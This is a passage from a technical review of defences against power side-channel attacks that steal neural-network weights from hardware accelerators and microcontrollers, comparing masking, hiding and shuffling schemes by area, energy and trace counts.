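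A neuron can't add its next input until the previous sum is ready. With an adder this slow, and one more cycle to store each result, a neuron with 784 inputs would need 79,184 cycles instead of 784. The researchers avoided this delay by working on 101 neurons in rotation, so that the adder starts a new addition every cycle. They chose hidden layers of 1,010 neurons, which divide evenly into groups of 101. Only the output layer, with ten neurons, is too small to keep the adder busy, and this accounts for nearly all of the increase in latency of about 3.5%, from 2.85 million to 2.94 million cycles.

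The area grew from 2,958 cells to 17,457, a factor of 5.9. About 65% of the increase is storage and control for the 101 running sums that keep the slow masked adder busy. The adder itself accounts for 14% and the random number generators for 17%.

A faster adder should therefore save a lot of area. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) tried a Kogge-Stone adder, which works out whether groups of bits will produce a carry or pass one on, and merges the groups in a few steps. It cut the time for an addition from 100 cycles to about 31 and the storage to about a third. It also has more masked products, which need more random bits. The smaller storage saved about 3,700 lookup tables, but the adder and its random number generators used about 2,600 more than before.

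The number of lookup tables fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times the unprotected figure. These ratios appear in the abstract as area-delay overheads, but they cover only lookup tables. The number of flip-flops hardly changed, going from 6.8 to 6.6 times, and the overhead for all cells fell from 5.9 to about 5.5 times. The researchers also made each layer start at a random neuron, a simple form of shuffling that added only 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops.

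They also tested a much smaller masked gate. It fits into a single lookup table and cuts the design's area by almost a factor of three, but transients inside the table leak, and the leakage test detected this after 270,000 traces. Dubey and colleagues suggest that such a gate may still be good enough, because an attacker can reconstruct some similar networks from their inputs and outputs alone with a few million queries, so there is little point in resisting more traces than that. This is a sensible way to set a target, but the gate falls well short of it.

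Longer tests are hard to run on such slow circuits. Recording two million traces for *BoMaNet* took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and calculating one set of t-scores took three days. The masked circuit passed, apart from a leak while loading the input. Evaluations of masked ciphers sometimes use up to 100 million traces, which would have taken about a year to record here.

### Changing the network's arithmetic

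Addition is easy to mask when the numbers wrap around. In arithmetic modulo 16, for example, the circuit can split 6 into 13 + 9 and 3 into 5 + 14. The first shares add up to 18, which wraps around to 2, and the second shares add up to 23, which wraps around to 7. Adding 2 and 7 gives 9, the correct sum. No carry passes between the shares, so two ordinary adders are enough, and the additions themselves need no random bits. This also avoids the sign problem, because a share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15.

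Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *ModuloNET*, therefore changed the network to suit the masking. All sums in their network wrap around at 32,768, and the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. The sum of 784 pixels can in principle reach 199,920, so some sums may wrap around and change sign. The researchers chose the modulus based on the sums that occur in their data. Wrapped sums can also be mistaken for the highest score, so the output layer first searches the positive half and uses the negative half only if the positive half contains no scores. Accuracy fell by less than half a percent on handwritten digits and by less than one percent for a convolutional network on small colour pictures.

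The circuit still needs XOR shares to find the sign of each sum. Cryptographers face the same problem with ciphers that mix arithmetic and Boolean operations. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent, in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares*, explain that each type is efficient to mask on its own but that switching between them adds much more overhead. In a binarized network, though, each activation is a single bit, so converting it back to additive shares takes a fairly small circuit. ModuloNET uses 10,644 cells, 39% fewer than BoMaNet, and runs at almost the same speed.

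The design also comes with proofs, which assume an attacker who can probe any one wire and see every signal that has influenced it since the last register. This covers the transients that caused problems in the earlier circuits. In the proof for the weighted sums, the first adder receives the pixel minus r if the weight is 1, and r minus the pixel if the weight is −1. Since r is equally likely to be any of the 32,768 values, so is the result in both cases, and the probe reveals nothing about the weight.

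Dubey and Aysu state in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* that this proof assumes that the attacker can't probe the circuit that creates the shares and that the weights are not split. They regard the unsplit weights as a problem only for profiled attacks, which they exclude. That is a large exclusion, given how well profiling worked for Fillo and colleagues on a Cortex-M4.

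### A coprocessor that runs different networks

The earlier circuits each run one fixed type of network. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (2023), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues attached a masked unit to PicoRV32, a very small open-source RISC-V processor, so that a program can set the number and size of the network's layers.

They added five instructions to the processor. One gives the masked unit the memory addresses of the inputs, weights and biases, and the layer sizes. Another fetches an input, and the remaining three start the computation of the input layer, a hidden layer and the output layer. A library wraps these instructions in four C functions, so programmers don't have to use them directly. The library adds only 328 bytes to the program.

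Each layer function has a switch that turns masking on or off. The unit's two MAC circuits each process one share when masking is on. When it is off, one adds up the even-numbered products and the other the odd-numbered ones, which halves the time. A network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs took 4,997 cycles unmasked and 10,150 masked, or about one millisecond at the 10 MHz clock used in the tests. The paper reports a slowdown of 2.077 times, but the ratio of these cycle counts is 2.03.

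This factor depends on the baseline. An ordinary accelerator with a single MAC circuit would take roughly as long as the masked mode, so a designer could also describe the overhead as one extra MAC circuit plus the masked logic around it. With either baseline, the increase in cycles is far below the sevenfold worst case for masking that the 2024 survey cited.

The whole system takes up 3,981 flip-flops and 4,797 lookup tables. The masked unit uses about 6,000 of these cells, three times as many as the processor, which uses about 2,000. An unmasked unit would also need some of those 6,000 cells, but the researchers give no area for one. Dubey and Aysu also had the system made as a 130-nanometre chip, with a 10 mm² layout that includes the processor and 16 KB of memory. They had only just received the chips and report no measurements from them.

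The switch is meant for developers who want to save time on layers that need no protection, for instance because they took them from a public network and retrained only the rest. Leaving public weights unmasked makes sense. The researchers also compare the switch to masking only the first and last rounds of a cipher, which is riskier. Their earlier *ModuloNET* masked every layer because newer attacks can target computations deep inside an algorithm.

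Tests on the small network suggest that the masking works. CPA on the unmasked version produced a significant correlation after 6,000 traces, while the same attack on the masked version failed with a million. In the leakage test, with a million traces in each group, the fully masked network stayed within the limits except in the input layer, where the circuit loads each pixel unmasked before splitting it into shares. When the researchers supplied pixels already split into shares, the leak disappeared.

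The input leak is of little use to an attacker who wants the weights, because they choose the inputs anyway. It matters much more for a device like the fitness tracker described by Maji and colleagues, where the input is the secret. Such a device would have to split the data before it reaches the accelerator, ideally at the sensor.

### Masked hardware against masked software

To compare their designs with the masked software of Athanasiou and colleagues, Dubey and colleagues estimated how long each would take to run a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs.

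| Design | Cells | Estimated cycles | Programmable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoMaNet | 17,457 | 420,000 | no |
| ModuloNET | 10,644 | 410,000 | no |
| RISC-V coprocessor | 8,778 | 467,000 | yes |
| Masked software (2022) | none | 19,700,000 | yes |

By this estimate, the coprocessor needs 42 times fewer cycles than the software. Only the software was measured on this network, which has 406,528 weights. For the hardware, the researchers assumed that running time grows in proportion to the number of weights. The coprocessor took 10,150 cycles on its test network of 8,832 weights, so it should take about 467,000 on this one. The assumption is reasonable for layers of this type, and probably a little unfavourable to the coprocessor, since a neuron's activation function takes a smaller share of the time when the neuron has more inputs.

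The software figure of 19.7 million cycles almost certainly comes from the desktop processor that Athanasiou and colleagues used for their other measurements, although Dubey and colleagues describe it as a microcontroller result. Athanasiou and colleagues ran only a reduced version of their 15-neuron network on a microcontroller. At two 32-bit shares per weight, the larger network would need 3.25 MB for its weights alone, which is more than any board in the 2024 survey can store. The figure also works out at about 48 cycles per weight, close to the 50 for their full-size 15-neuron network. A microcontroller would probably need more cycles than a desktop processor, so the gap may be wider than 42 times.

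The two designs don't offer the same protection, though. The software splits the weights as well as the inputs, which is extra work the coprocessor avoids. Clock rates also affect the comparison. The software's 19.7 million cycles take 117 milliseconds at 168 MHz, the speed of the Cortex-M4 in its leakage test, while the coprocessor's 467,000 cycles take 47 milliseconds at the 10 MHz used in its tests. The coprocessor could surely run faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

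Memory may be the bigger advantage. With one bit per weight and no second share, the same network's weights take about 51 KB, which fits easily on an ordinary microcontroller. Most of this saving comes from binarizing the network, which a software developer can also do.

### Leakage from a heated chip

The proofs for ModuloNET assume that the power drawn by one share doesn't depend on the other. *Bake It Till You Make It* (Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker can violate this assumption by heating the chip.

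The design files weren't public, so the researchers rebuilt ModuloNET from its description and checked it with a verification tool called VERICA. The check found a leak at normal temperature in the conversion from XOR shares to additive shares, where the circuit wrote sensitive values to memory and read them back. They changed the circuit slightly, and the repaired version passed the leakage test and withstood an attempted attack. They note that the original team probably avoided the problem in practice, since its own tests found no leak.

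The researchers then heated the chip by rapidly writing alternating 1s and 0s into its input memory, which draws enough power to raise the temperature. An attacker only has to supply suitable inputs to do this. On the hot chip, t-scores exceeded the limit at some points in the trace, and the researchers recovered secret weights with an ordinary first-order attack. Heating the chip from outside produced a similar leak.

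This can happen without any error in the logic, as in the earlier example of a secret bit split by XOR. The shares of a 0 (00 or 11) and the shares of a 1 (01 or 10) both draw 1 unit of current on average. If the two halves of the circuit affect each other, for instance through the shared power supply, two 1s might draw 2.2 units instead of 2. The average then rises to 1.1 for a secret 0 but stays at 1 for a secret 1, so an attacker can tell them apart by comparing averages.

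The proofs don't cover chips whose shares influence each other, so Mehta and colleagues' results don't reveal a mistake in them. The results do mean that a proof and a million clean traces at room temperature can't guarantee security at the upper end of a chip's temperature range. An evaluator should repeat the leakage test on a hot chip, especially if an attacker could hold the device and heat it externally. It is still unclear how strong the effect would be on a finished microcontroller, since the experiments used an FPGA with its own type of memory blocks.

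### Beyond one-bit weights

Many TinyML networks use 8-bit weights, and Dubey and colleagues describe how to extend their unit to them, although they report no results. Multiplication would be easy. The weights aren't split, so the circuit multiplies each input share by the plain weight, which takes two multiplications instead of the four needed in software that splits both inputs and weights. ReLU would be harder than the sign function of a binarized network because the circuit has to convert the whole sum to XOR shares and then combine the sign bit with every other bit through a masked gate. Max pooling needs a masked comparison for every pair of values. These steps occur at most once per neuron, so in layers with many inputs the slowdown might stay close to a factor of two.

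Other researchers are also working on networks that use more than single-bit values. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites a masked accelerator from 2023 for fixed-point numbers, which are fractions stored as scaled integers. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding side-channel protection to edge TPUs, which are integer accelerators for small devices.

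*Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* takes an approach related to ModuloNET's for convolutional networks, using a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders for several small moduli. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, 17 becomes 2, 2, 3 and 4 becomes 1, 4, 4. Adding them position by position gives 0, 1, 0, which is 21. Addition and multiplication need no carries between positions, which suits sums of products. The activation function is again the difficult step, because no single remainder shows whether a number is positive, so a circuit has to combine the remainders to compute a ReLU.

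## A masked accelerator in 28-nanometre silicon, and what its area means for a whole chip

FPGA cell counts don't convert into square millimetres, so only a manufactured chip can show how much silicon a masked accelerator takes up. *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) presents one made in a 28-nanometre process. The accelerator masks both the weights and the inputs and uses 8-bit numbers, whereas the FPGA designs used single-bit weights. It runs fully connected and one-dimensional convolutional networks, which suit signals such as heart recordings. Three of the researchers, Saurav Maji, Utsav Banerjee and Anantha Chandrakasan, had earlier recovered weights from unprotected microcontrollers in *Leaky Nets*.

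### Three shares, with one always missing

A threshold implementation prevents leaks from late-arriving signals by giving each part of the circuit only some of the shares, so no part can combine all of them, whatever order the signals arrive in. Flip-flops between gates keep the parts separate.

The standard version splits each bit into three shares, so that a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ a₃. The AND of two split bits then consists of nine products, which the circuit divides into three groups:

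p₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

p₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

p₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

Each product appears once, so p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ = ab. The circuit for p₁ receives neither a₁ nor b₁, and each of the other two also lacks one share of each input. Any two of the three shares are random bits, so nothing inside any one of these circuits depends on a or b.

The output shares are still flawed because they aren't evenly distributed. There are four ways to split each of a and b, which makes 16 combinations. If a and b are both 0, p₁ and p₂ are both 0 in 7 of the 16. If a and b are both 1, p₁ and p₂ are both 0 in only 5. One of the circuits in the next gate would receive p₁ and p₂ together, so its power consumption would depend slightly on the secret. Mixing a fresh random bit into the products fixes this, as Maji shows for this gate in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power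 Side-Channel Attacks*.

Even with a third share, the scheme is only first-order, like most of the masking in the previous sections, because each circuit handles two shares and an attacker who combines readings from two circuits has all three. It does resist transients better than that earlier masking.

### Replacing multiplication with a shift

This protection takes up a lot of chip area. *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* (Ashok, 2024) gives the area of a one-bit multiplication built this way as 48 gate-equivalents, a unit based on the area of one simple logic gate. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a review by Lee, Ashok and colleagues, including Maji and Chandrakasan, reports that a threshold implementation of ordinary MAC circuitry raises an accelerator's energy consumption by a factor of 37.9.

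The 28-nanometre chip avoids most of this by allowing only weights that are powers of two, such as 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying by 4 shifts every bit two places to the left, which can be done on each share separately. For example, 5 can be split into the shares 12, 10 and 3, since 12 ⊕ 10 ⊕ 3 = 5. Shifting each share two places left gives 48, 40 and 12, and 48 ⊕ 40 ⊕ 12 = 20, the correct product. This step needs no AND gates or random bits.

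Adding the products still involves carries, which require masked AND gates. Shifting and adding can also leave shares that depend on each other. According to Lee and colleagues, the circuit avoids combining such shares where possible and adds fresh random bits where it can't.

The random bits come from Trivium, a stream cipher that expands a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits. BoMaNet also used Trivium but didn't mask it. An attacker who learned the state of an unmasked generator from its power consumption could predict the masks, so Maji and colleagues built Trivium itself as a threshold implementation. This adds fairly little circuitry because the cipher uses only three AND gates for each bit it produces.

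Trivium also decrypts the weights, which the chip stores encrypted. Encryption protects them against an attacker who reads the memory or taps the connection to it. The inputs need another safeguard. Every neuron in a layer uses the same inputs, so a single trace contains many operations on each one, which an attacker can combine in horizontal power analysis. To make this harder, the chip processes the inputs in random order before the MACs.

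Restricting the weights loses some precision, since a weight of 3 has to become 2 or 4. Lee and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as negligible for detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures. In MIT News' *Toward a stronger defense of personal data*, however, Maji says that the saving reduces accuracy, so the designer has to choose the network carefully. A developer would have to test the effect on their own network, and probably retrain it with the restricted weights.

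### What the chip measured

The longer account of the chip, *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, gives the chip's area as 0.159 mm² and its speed as 125 MHz at 0.95 volts. The table combines these figures with measurements from Maji's slides. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| | Unprotected | Masked | Ratio |
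| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 0.097 mm² (calculated) | 0.159 mm² | 1.64 |
| Energy per MAC | 2.1 pJ | 11.5 pJ | 5.5 |
| Time for 50 MACs | | | 1.4 |
| Traces until the leakage test fails | about 1,200 | more than 2 million | |

The researchers also attacked both versions and, according to MIT News, recovered hidden information from the unprotected design with about 1,000 traces but could not do so from the masked one with two million. These results are as good as those of the FPGA designs, and they come from a finished chip, with the wires and transistors of a real product.

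The 64% overhead isn't directly comparable with BoMaNet's 5.9-fold growth. The FPGA figures leave out memory blocks, while Maji notes that the chip figure covers the whole accelerator, including the extra SRAM that masking requires. Memory takes up a lot of space, and masking may enlarge it much less than the logic. If memory made up 87% of an accelerator's original area and stayed the same size, 5.9-fold growth in the logic would add only 64% to the total area.

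A slower accelerator also needs more area to do the same work in the same time. In a comparison of protected chips, *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro with Protections* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports that masking reduces the 28-nanometre chip's throughput per square millimetre by a factor of 2.30, which is the area ratio times the time ratio (1.64 × 1.4). The paper also gives a factor of 6.1, apparently for a version with ordinary multipliers, so much of the low overhead depends on the power-of-two weights.

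Their own chip, made in a 14-nanometre process, doesn't have that restriction. It does its arithmetic inside the memory, next to the cells that hold the weights, and also uses three shares. Its multipliers use XNOR gates, which output 1 when two bits are equal, instead of AND gates. XNOR gates work on split values without fresh random bits, and they reduce the area of a one-bit multiplication from 48 gate-equivalents to 6. The adders also preserve the even distribution of the shares, so the chip needs random bits only once, at the start. The method has a negligible effect on accuracy.

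Even so, with one-bit inputs, protection reduces throughput per square millimetre by a factor of 6.2 and increases energy per operation by a factor of 13. With 8-bit inputs, the factors calculated from the published measurements are about 11 and 16. A designer can't assume that the 64% figure applies to other masked accelerators. Ingrid Verbauwhede, a hardware security researcher who didn't work on the 28-nanometre chip, told MIT News that it succeeds because the designers chose arithmetic that is easy to mask and planned the security from the start.

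### Hiding the count in a binary network

Hiding avoids the extra shares. *Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a binarized network that computes inside its memory. The memory cells compare input bits with weight bits, and a counter adds up the matches for each neuron. The memory delivers 128 results, eight at a time, and the counter processes them one by one.

An ordinary counter changes only when it receives a 1, so its power consumption reveals the matches. On the unprotected version, correlation power analysis recovered weights after 4,500 traces, testing 16 guesses for each group of four weights.

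The protected design changes two things. First, a pseudorandom generator sets the order in which the eight results reach the counter. It gets a new starting point after every eight results and a true random number after every 128.

Second, the counter changes on every clock cycle. It goes up by one for each 1, and alternates between going up and down by one for successive 0s. The table follows an example from the paper.

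| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Protected counter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Pairs of 0s cancel out. The number of 0s here is odd, so the circuit subtracts one at the end and gets 3, the correct count. The counter also uses Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbouring values differ in exactly one bit. In ordinary binary, going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) flips three bits.

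In a 40-nanometre process, the protection added 37% to the area and 51.2% to the power consumption, with no delay. BoMaNet's masking added 470% to the area and 683% to the power consumption of the same circuit. The accuracy of a small digit-recognition network fell by 0.48%, a loss that a decoder for the Gray code would prevent.

These percentages, however, are relative to only the circuit around the counter, which occupies 498 square micrometres and excludes the memory that makes up most of such a device. The protection adds about 184 square micrometres, roughly a thousandth of the area of the 28-nanometre accelerator. That leaves little room for a true random number generator, so the figure probably excludes one. The percentages show that hiding needs far less circuitry than masking for this counter, but a designer can't compare the 37% with the 64% for the whole masked accelerator.

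The main disadvantage compared with masking is that individual values can still depend on the secret, because the true values still pass through the circuit. The counter's average signal-to-noise ratio fell sevenfold, from 6.6 to −1.8 decibels, but the remaining signal is still about two-thirds as strong as the noise.

The random order also gives less protection than the paper's theoretical argument implies. Mir and colleagues calculate that a complete order repeats with a probability of (1/8)¹⁶, or about 4 in 10¹⁵, and conclude that an attacker could not collect enough traces. But an attacker who wants a few weights only needs the relevant result to reach the counter in the same cycle each time, and there are only eight possible cycles. By the rule the paper uses, an event that lines up once in eight runs takes 8², or 64, times as many traces, which would be 288,000 instead of 4,500. An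 attacker could also add up the power over all eight cycles, which would make their order irrelevant. The even activity of the counter therefore has to provide much of the protection.

CPA failed with a million traces, and the leakage test results also stayed within their limits. The traces came from an FPGA, but the area figures are for 40-nanometre silicon. Hiding depends on how evenly the actual wires and transistors behave, so a finished chip would need its own test.

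Hiding can also work well in silicon, as an earlier chip shows. It randomises the order of operations, randomly assigns multiplications to its arithmetic units, and adds a circuit that evens out the total power consumption. In Ashok and colleagues' comparison, this 40-nanometre chip resisted CPA for more than 200 million traces and has a leakage-test figure of 55 million. Protection multiplied its energy consumption by 1.76 and reduced its throughput per square millimetre by a factor of 2.27. On these numbers, it has about the same area overhead as the masked chip, needs much less extra energy and has withstood an attack with more traces. However, it lacks masking's theoretical guarantee, so the evidence for its security comes only from the attacks tried so far.

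### How much larger the whole die becomes

An accelerator is only one part of a microcontroller, and the manufacturer pays for the whole die. If the die has area A and the unprotected accelerator takes up a share s of it, the accelerator's area is sA. A protection with overhead o adds o × sA, so the die grows by

(o × s × A) / A = s × o

If the accelerator takes up 5% of the die, a 64% area overhead enlarges the die by 3.2%. An accelerator that grows 5.9-fold has an overhead of 490%, which enlarges the die by 24.5%. The second figure is only a rough guide because it is calculated by treating FPGA cells as silicon area.

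The 5% is an assumption. Manufacturers of Cortex-M microcontrollers rarely publish the areas needed to check it, but research chips of a similar class give some idea of the range. *SamurAI* (2023) describes a 4.52 mm² chip for battery-powered sensors, also made in a 28-nanometre process. Without masking, the accelerator would fill about 2.1% of a die that size, and masking would add another 1.4%.

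*Vega* (2021) gives a full area breakdown for a 12 mm² chip in a 22-nanometre process. The chip's 4 MB of permanent magnetic storage, used in place of flash, takes up 29.9% of the area. The section with the main processor and 1.6 MB of SRAM takes up 22.4%. A cluster containing nine more processor cores, their memory and a neural accelerator takes up 12.3%, so the accelerator alone takes up less.

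An accelerator takes up a larger share of a chip built around it. SamurAI's own accelerator, with 264 KB of memory, occupies "a major portion" of the circuit. The last row of the table assumes that the accelerator fills half the die in such a design.

| Unprotected accelerator | Share of die | Growth at 64% overhead | Growth if 5.9-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmasked 28-nanometre design on a SamurAI-sized die | 2.1% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
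| Assumed typical case | 5% | 3.2% | 24.5% |
| Vega's whole cluster (upper limit) | 12.3% | 7.9% | 60% |
| Assumed accelerator-centred chip | 50% | 32% | 245% |

A dedicated keyword-spotting chip falls near the third row. *TinyVers* (2023), which compares small machine-learning chips, lists one with an area of 0.55 mm² in a 28-nanometre process. It would take up about 12% of a die the size of SamurAI's.

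Many commercial microcontrollers use older processes, in which the same accelerator would be larger. But the processor and memory would also be larger, so the accelerator's share of the chip's area should change less than its absolute area.

The area is therefore hard to call prohibitive for a small accelerator like the 28-nanometre chip. Masking adds 0.062 mm², roughly the space of 20 to 40 KB of SRAM, judging by the density of Vega's memory. By comparison, the keyword spotter in the 2024 survey needs 216 KB. The survey's conclusion fits better where the accelerator fills much of the die or the network needs arithmetic that is hard to mask. It also still applies to buyers of existing microcontrollers, who can't add an accelerator.

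### Why energy may be the tighter limit

Masking the 28-nanometre accelerator multiplies its area by 1.64 and its energy by 5.5. The extra area is a one-time manufacturing cost, whereas the device uses the extra energy on every inference, so on a battery-powered device the energy could well be the bigger problem.

In one application, the TinyVers chip monitors a machine's sound for signs of wear, runs a small network, and then sleeps. It is active 5% of the time and draws 9.5 microwatts on average, so a coin cell holding 675 milliwatt-hours would last about eight years, ignoring the battery's own losses. If all its work while awake took 5.5 times the energy, the average would rise to about 47 microwatts and the battery would last about 20 months.

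That is the worst case, because masking the accelerator wouldn't affect the energy the chip spends on recording sound and preparing it on the main processor. If we assume the accelerator uses a fifth of the active energy, the battery would last about four and a half years. A device that listens all the time, such as a keyword spotter, spends less time asleep, so masking would increase its average energy use by a larger proportion.

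Memory access can reduce the percentage overhead further. *XNOR Neural Engine* (2018) describes a binary accelerator inside a microcontroller system. When its data was in SRAM, the memory and its connections used 7.1 times as much power as the computation. If masking multiplied the computation's power by 5.5 and changed nothing else, total power would rise by 56%, from 8.1 to 12.6 times the power of the unmasked computation. The increase would be larger if the accelerator also had to move extra shares to and from memory.

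The comparison also depends on what the accelerator replaces. Vega's main processor performs at most 200 billion 8-bit operations per joule, or at least 10 pJ per MAC if a MAC counts as two operations. The masked accelerator uses 11.5 pJ. The two chips differ in process and in what their energy figures include, but a device that moves its network from software to a masked accelerator might use about as much energy as before. Its battery life would then hardly change, and it would lose the energy savings that an unmasked accelerator offers.

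### Regulators and random voltages

Another approach leaves the accelerator's logic alone and disturbs the power measurements. In their survey, Huckelberry and colleagues consider this more realistic for small devices than masking. They point to voltage regulators built into the chip, which separate the circuit's internal supply from the pin where an attacker measures. They say these regulators can be efficient in power and area but require special packaging. They give no percentages for power or area, so a designer can't yet compare the regulators with the masked chip's figures of 64% and 5.5 times.

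A regulator also doesn't stop electromagnetic emission, so an attacker with a probe above the accelerator may still pick up signals that no longer reach the supply pin.

Random voltage scaling deliberately varies a chip's power consumption, which rises roughly with the square of the voltage. The same operation draws about 65% more power at 0.9 volts than at 0.7. Circuits also run faster at higher voltages, so operations shift in time if the clock follows the voltage. An attacker who averages many traces therefore mixes readings from different moments and power levels.

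Chen, Goins and colleagues (2023), in *Island-based Random Dynamic Voltage Scaling vs ML-Enhanced Power Side-Channel Attacks*, divided a circuit into islands whose voltages vary independently. They then developed a machine-learning attack to undo the resulting misalignment of the power traces. The attack succeeded against three or fewer independent voltages but failed against four with 200,000 traces. The masked chip withstood ten times as many traces, though the circuits and attacks differ.

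Their 12-nanometre test chip runs AES-256, and the result may not carry over to neural networks, because an attacker needs only approximate weights. An inference also repeats the same kind of operation thousands of times, which gives the attacker more chances to work out the voltage at each moment. Huckelberry and colleagues add that few ordinary microcontrollers offer these techniques, so for now chip designers can use them but developers who buy finished parts mostly cannot.

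## Random order and random skipping: shuffling and MACPruning

Two kinds of hiding work entirely in software, so developers can use them on existing microcontrollers. Shuffling performs a neuron's multiplications in a random order, and MACPruning, a newer method, skips some of them at random. Both add little overhead, but researchers have broken both. Shuffling now has a fix, but random skipping is harder to fix because the skipping itself causes the weakness.

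### How a random order slows an attack

A neuron adds up products, and the order of the additions doesn't change the sum, apart from small floating-point rounding differences. A program can therefore choose a new random order before every inference and still get the same answer.

Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares the same moment in many traces. Without shuffling, a chip computing a neuron with seven inputs always uses the first weight at the same moment. With shuffling, it uses that weight at that moment in only one run out of seven and other weights in the rest, so the correlation falls to about a seventh. The number of traces an attack needs grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about 7² = 49 times as many. With 784 inputs, the factor is about 615,000.

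An attacker can reduce this factor by adding up the power over the whole neuron, as with the randomly ordered counter in the previous section. The total also contains the noise from all the other multiplications, so the attack still needs roughly seven times as many traces for seven inputs, or 784 times as many for 784. The running sum is no longer much use, because the attacker doesn't know which products it contains at any moment. Without it, they can't easily tell a weight of 5 from a weight of 10.

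*Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (Brosch, Probst and Sigl, 2022) shuffled both the neurons in a layer and the multiplications within each neuron on a microcontroller. *Make Shuffling Great Again* reports their estimate that an attack on a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million traces. The quadratic rule gives a similar figure. Ten neurons with 15 inputs each have 150 multiplications, and 150² is 22,500, so an attack that took 2,000 traces without shuffling would take 45 million with it.

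### A leak in the routine that draws the order

Programs usually generate the random order with the Fisher-Yates routine. For four inputs, it starts with the list 1, 2, 3, 4. It draws a random number, say 9, and divides it by 4. The remainder is 1, which selects the second entry (0 would select the first). The routine swaps that entry with the last one, so the list becomes 1, 4, 3, 2. It then repeats this with the first three entries, dividing by 3, and finally with the first two, dividing by 2.

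*BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) found that the chip's power consumption during these divisions reveals the numbers it divides, and therefore the remainders. An attacker who knows the remainders knows every swap and can put the pieces of each trace back in their original order, which removes the protection completely. The paper proposes a small hardware unit that shuffles without this routine. The unit adds 2.46% to the area of a Cortex-M0+ system, 3.28% to its power consumption and 0.56% to its running time. These overheads are very low, but only a chip designer can add the unit.

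In January 2025, Puškáč and colleagues, in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the routine in software. For each divisor n, the program stores a secret number s that has no common factor with n, and a second number s′ chosen so that s × s′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. It draws two random numbers, r and r₂, and calculates

t = (r × s + r₂ × n) mod n

j = (t × s′) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The term r₂ × n vanishes in the remainder, and s and s′ cancel out, so j is the remainder of r, as in the original routine.

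If n = 7, s = 3, s′ = 5 and r = 9, the position to swap is 9 mod 7 = 2. With r₂ = 4, the chip divides 9 × 3 + 4 × 7 = 55 by 7 and gets a remainder of 6. An attacker who reads 55 and 6 from the trace doesn't see the 9 or the 2. The program then multiplies 6 by s′ to get 30, and the remainder when 30 is divided by 7 is the swap position, 2.

That last step would normally need another division, which would also leak. The program avoids the division with Blakely's method, which multiplies one binary digit at a time. It starts from 0. For each digit of 6, which is 110 in binary, it doubles the result, adds 5 if the digit is 1, and subtracts 7 up to twice until the result is below 7. The first digit gives 5, the second gives 15, which reduces to 1, and the third gives 2. The number of subtractions depends on the secret, so a careful developer would write this step in constant time to avoid replacing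 the power leak with a timing leak.

### What the repair costs and how well it holds

The repair needs memory for two arrays, each with about as many entries as the largest layer has neurons. With 1,000 neurons and two-byte entries, that is about 4 KB. The time overhead depends on the layer size.

| Neurons per layer | Shuffling routine alone, repaired against original | Whole network, repaired against original shuffling |
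| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.48 times | 4% more time |
| 1,000 | 3.38 times | 0.49% more time |

The percentage falls because shuffling work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of multiplications grows with the square of that number. Compared with a network that doesn't shuffle, the overhead is between 4% and 10%.

Puškáč and colleagues tested the repaired version on a Cortex-M4, using a network with only seven inputs, which favours the attacker. CPA recovered a weight from the unshuffled network with a few hundred traces, but recovered only the sign of the weight from the shuffled network with 50,000. By the quadratic rule, shuffling seven inputs should raise the number of traces needed from a few hundred to between 10,000 and 25,000, so shuffling worked better than expected. Even the sign may have been right only because the attack was biased. The researchers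 suspect that it favoured a positive sign because most of the other values in the neuron were positive, and the two weights whose results they show, 1.43 and 0.99, are both positive.

This experiment tested only the ordinary attack on the weights. The claim that the divisions no longer reveal the order rests on a theoretical argument, parts of which look optimistic. For 20 neurons, there are about 2⁴⁵ possible sets of secret numbers, which would take a million years to try at one per second. But each swap in the Fisher-Yates routine permanently fixes one position, so an attacker might be able to test the secret numbers one at a time, with far fewer guesses. The program also uses the same order for every neuron in a layer. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the chip therefore loads the known inputs in the same sequence hundreds of times, and an attacker who averages those loads might learn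 the order without looking at the divisions.

### Leakage that averages don't show

The standard leakage test compares the averages of two groups of traces, so it can miss a difference that leaves the averages equal. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, used the Anderson-Darling test instead, which compares the whole distribution of the readings. At each moment, they pooled the n readings from each group and sorted them from lowest to highest. If Mᵢ is the number of readings from the first group among the lowest i, the score is

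A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i(2n − i))

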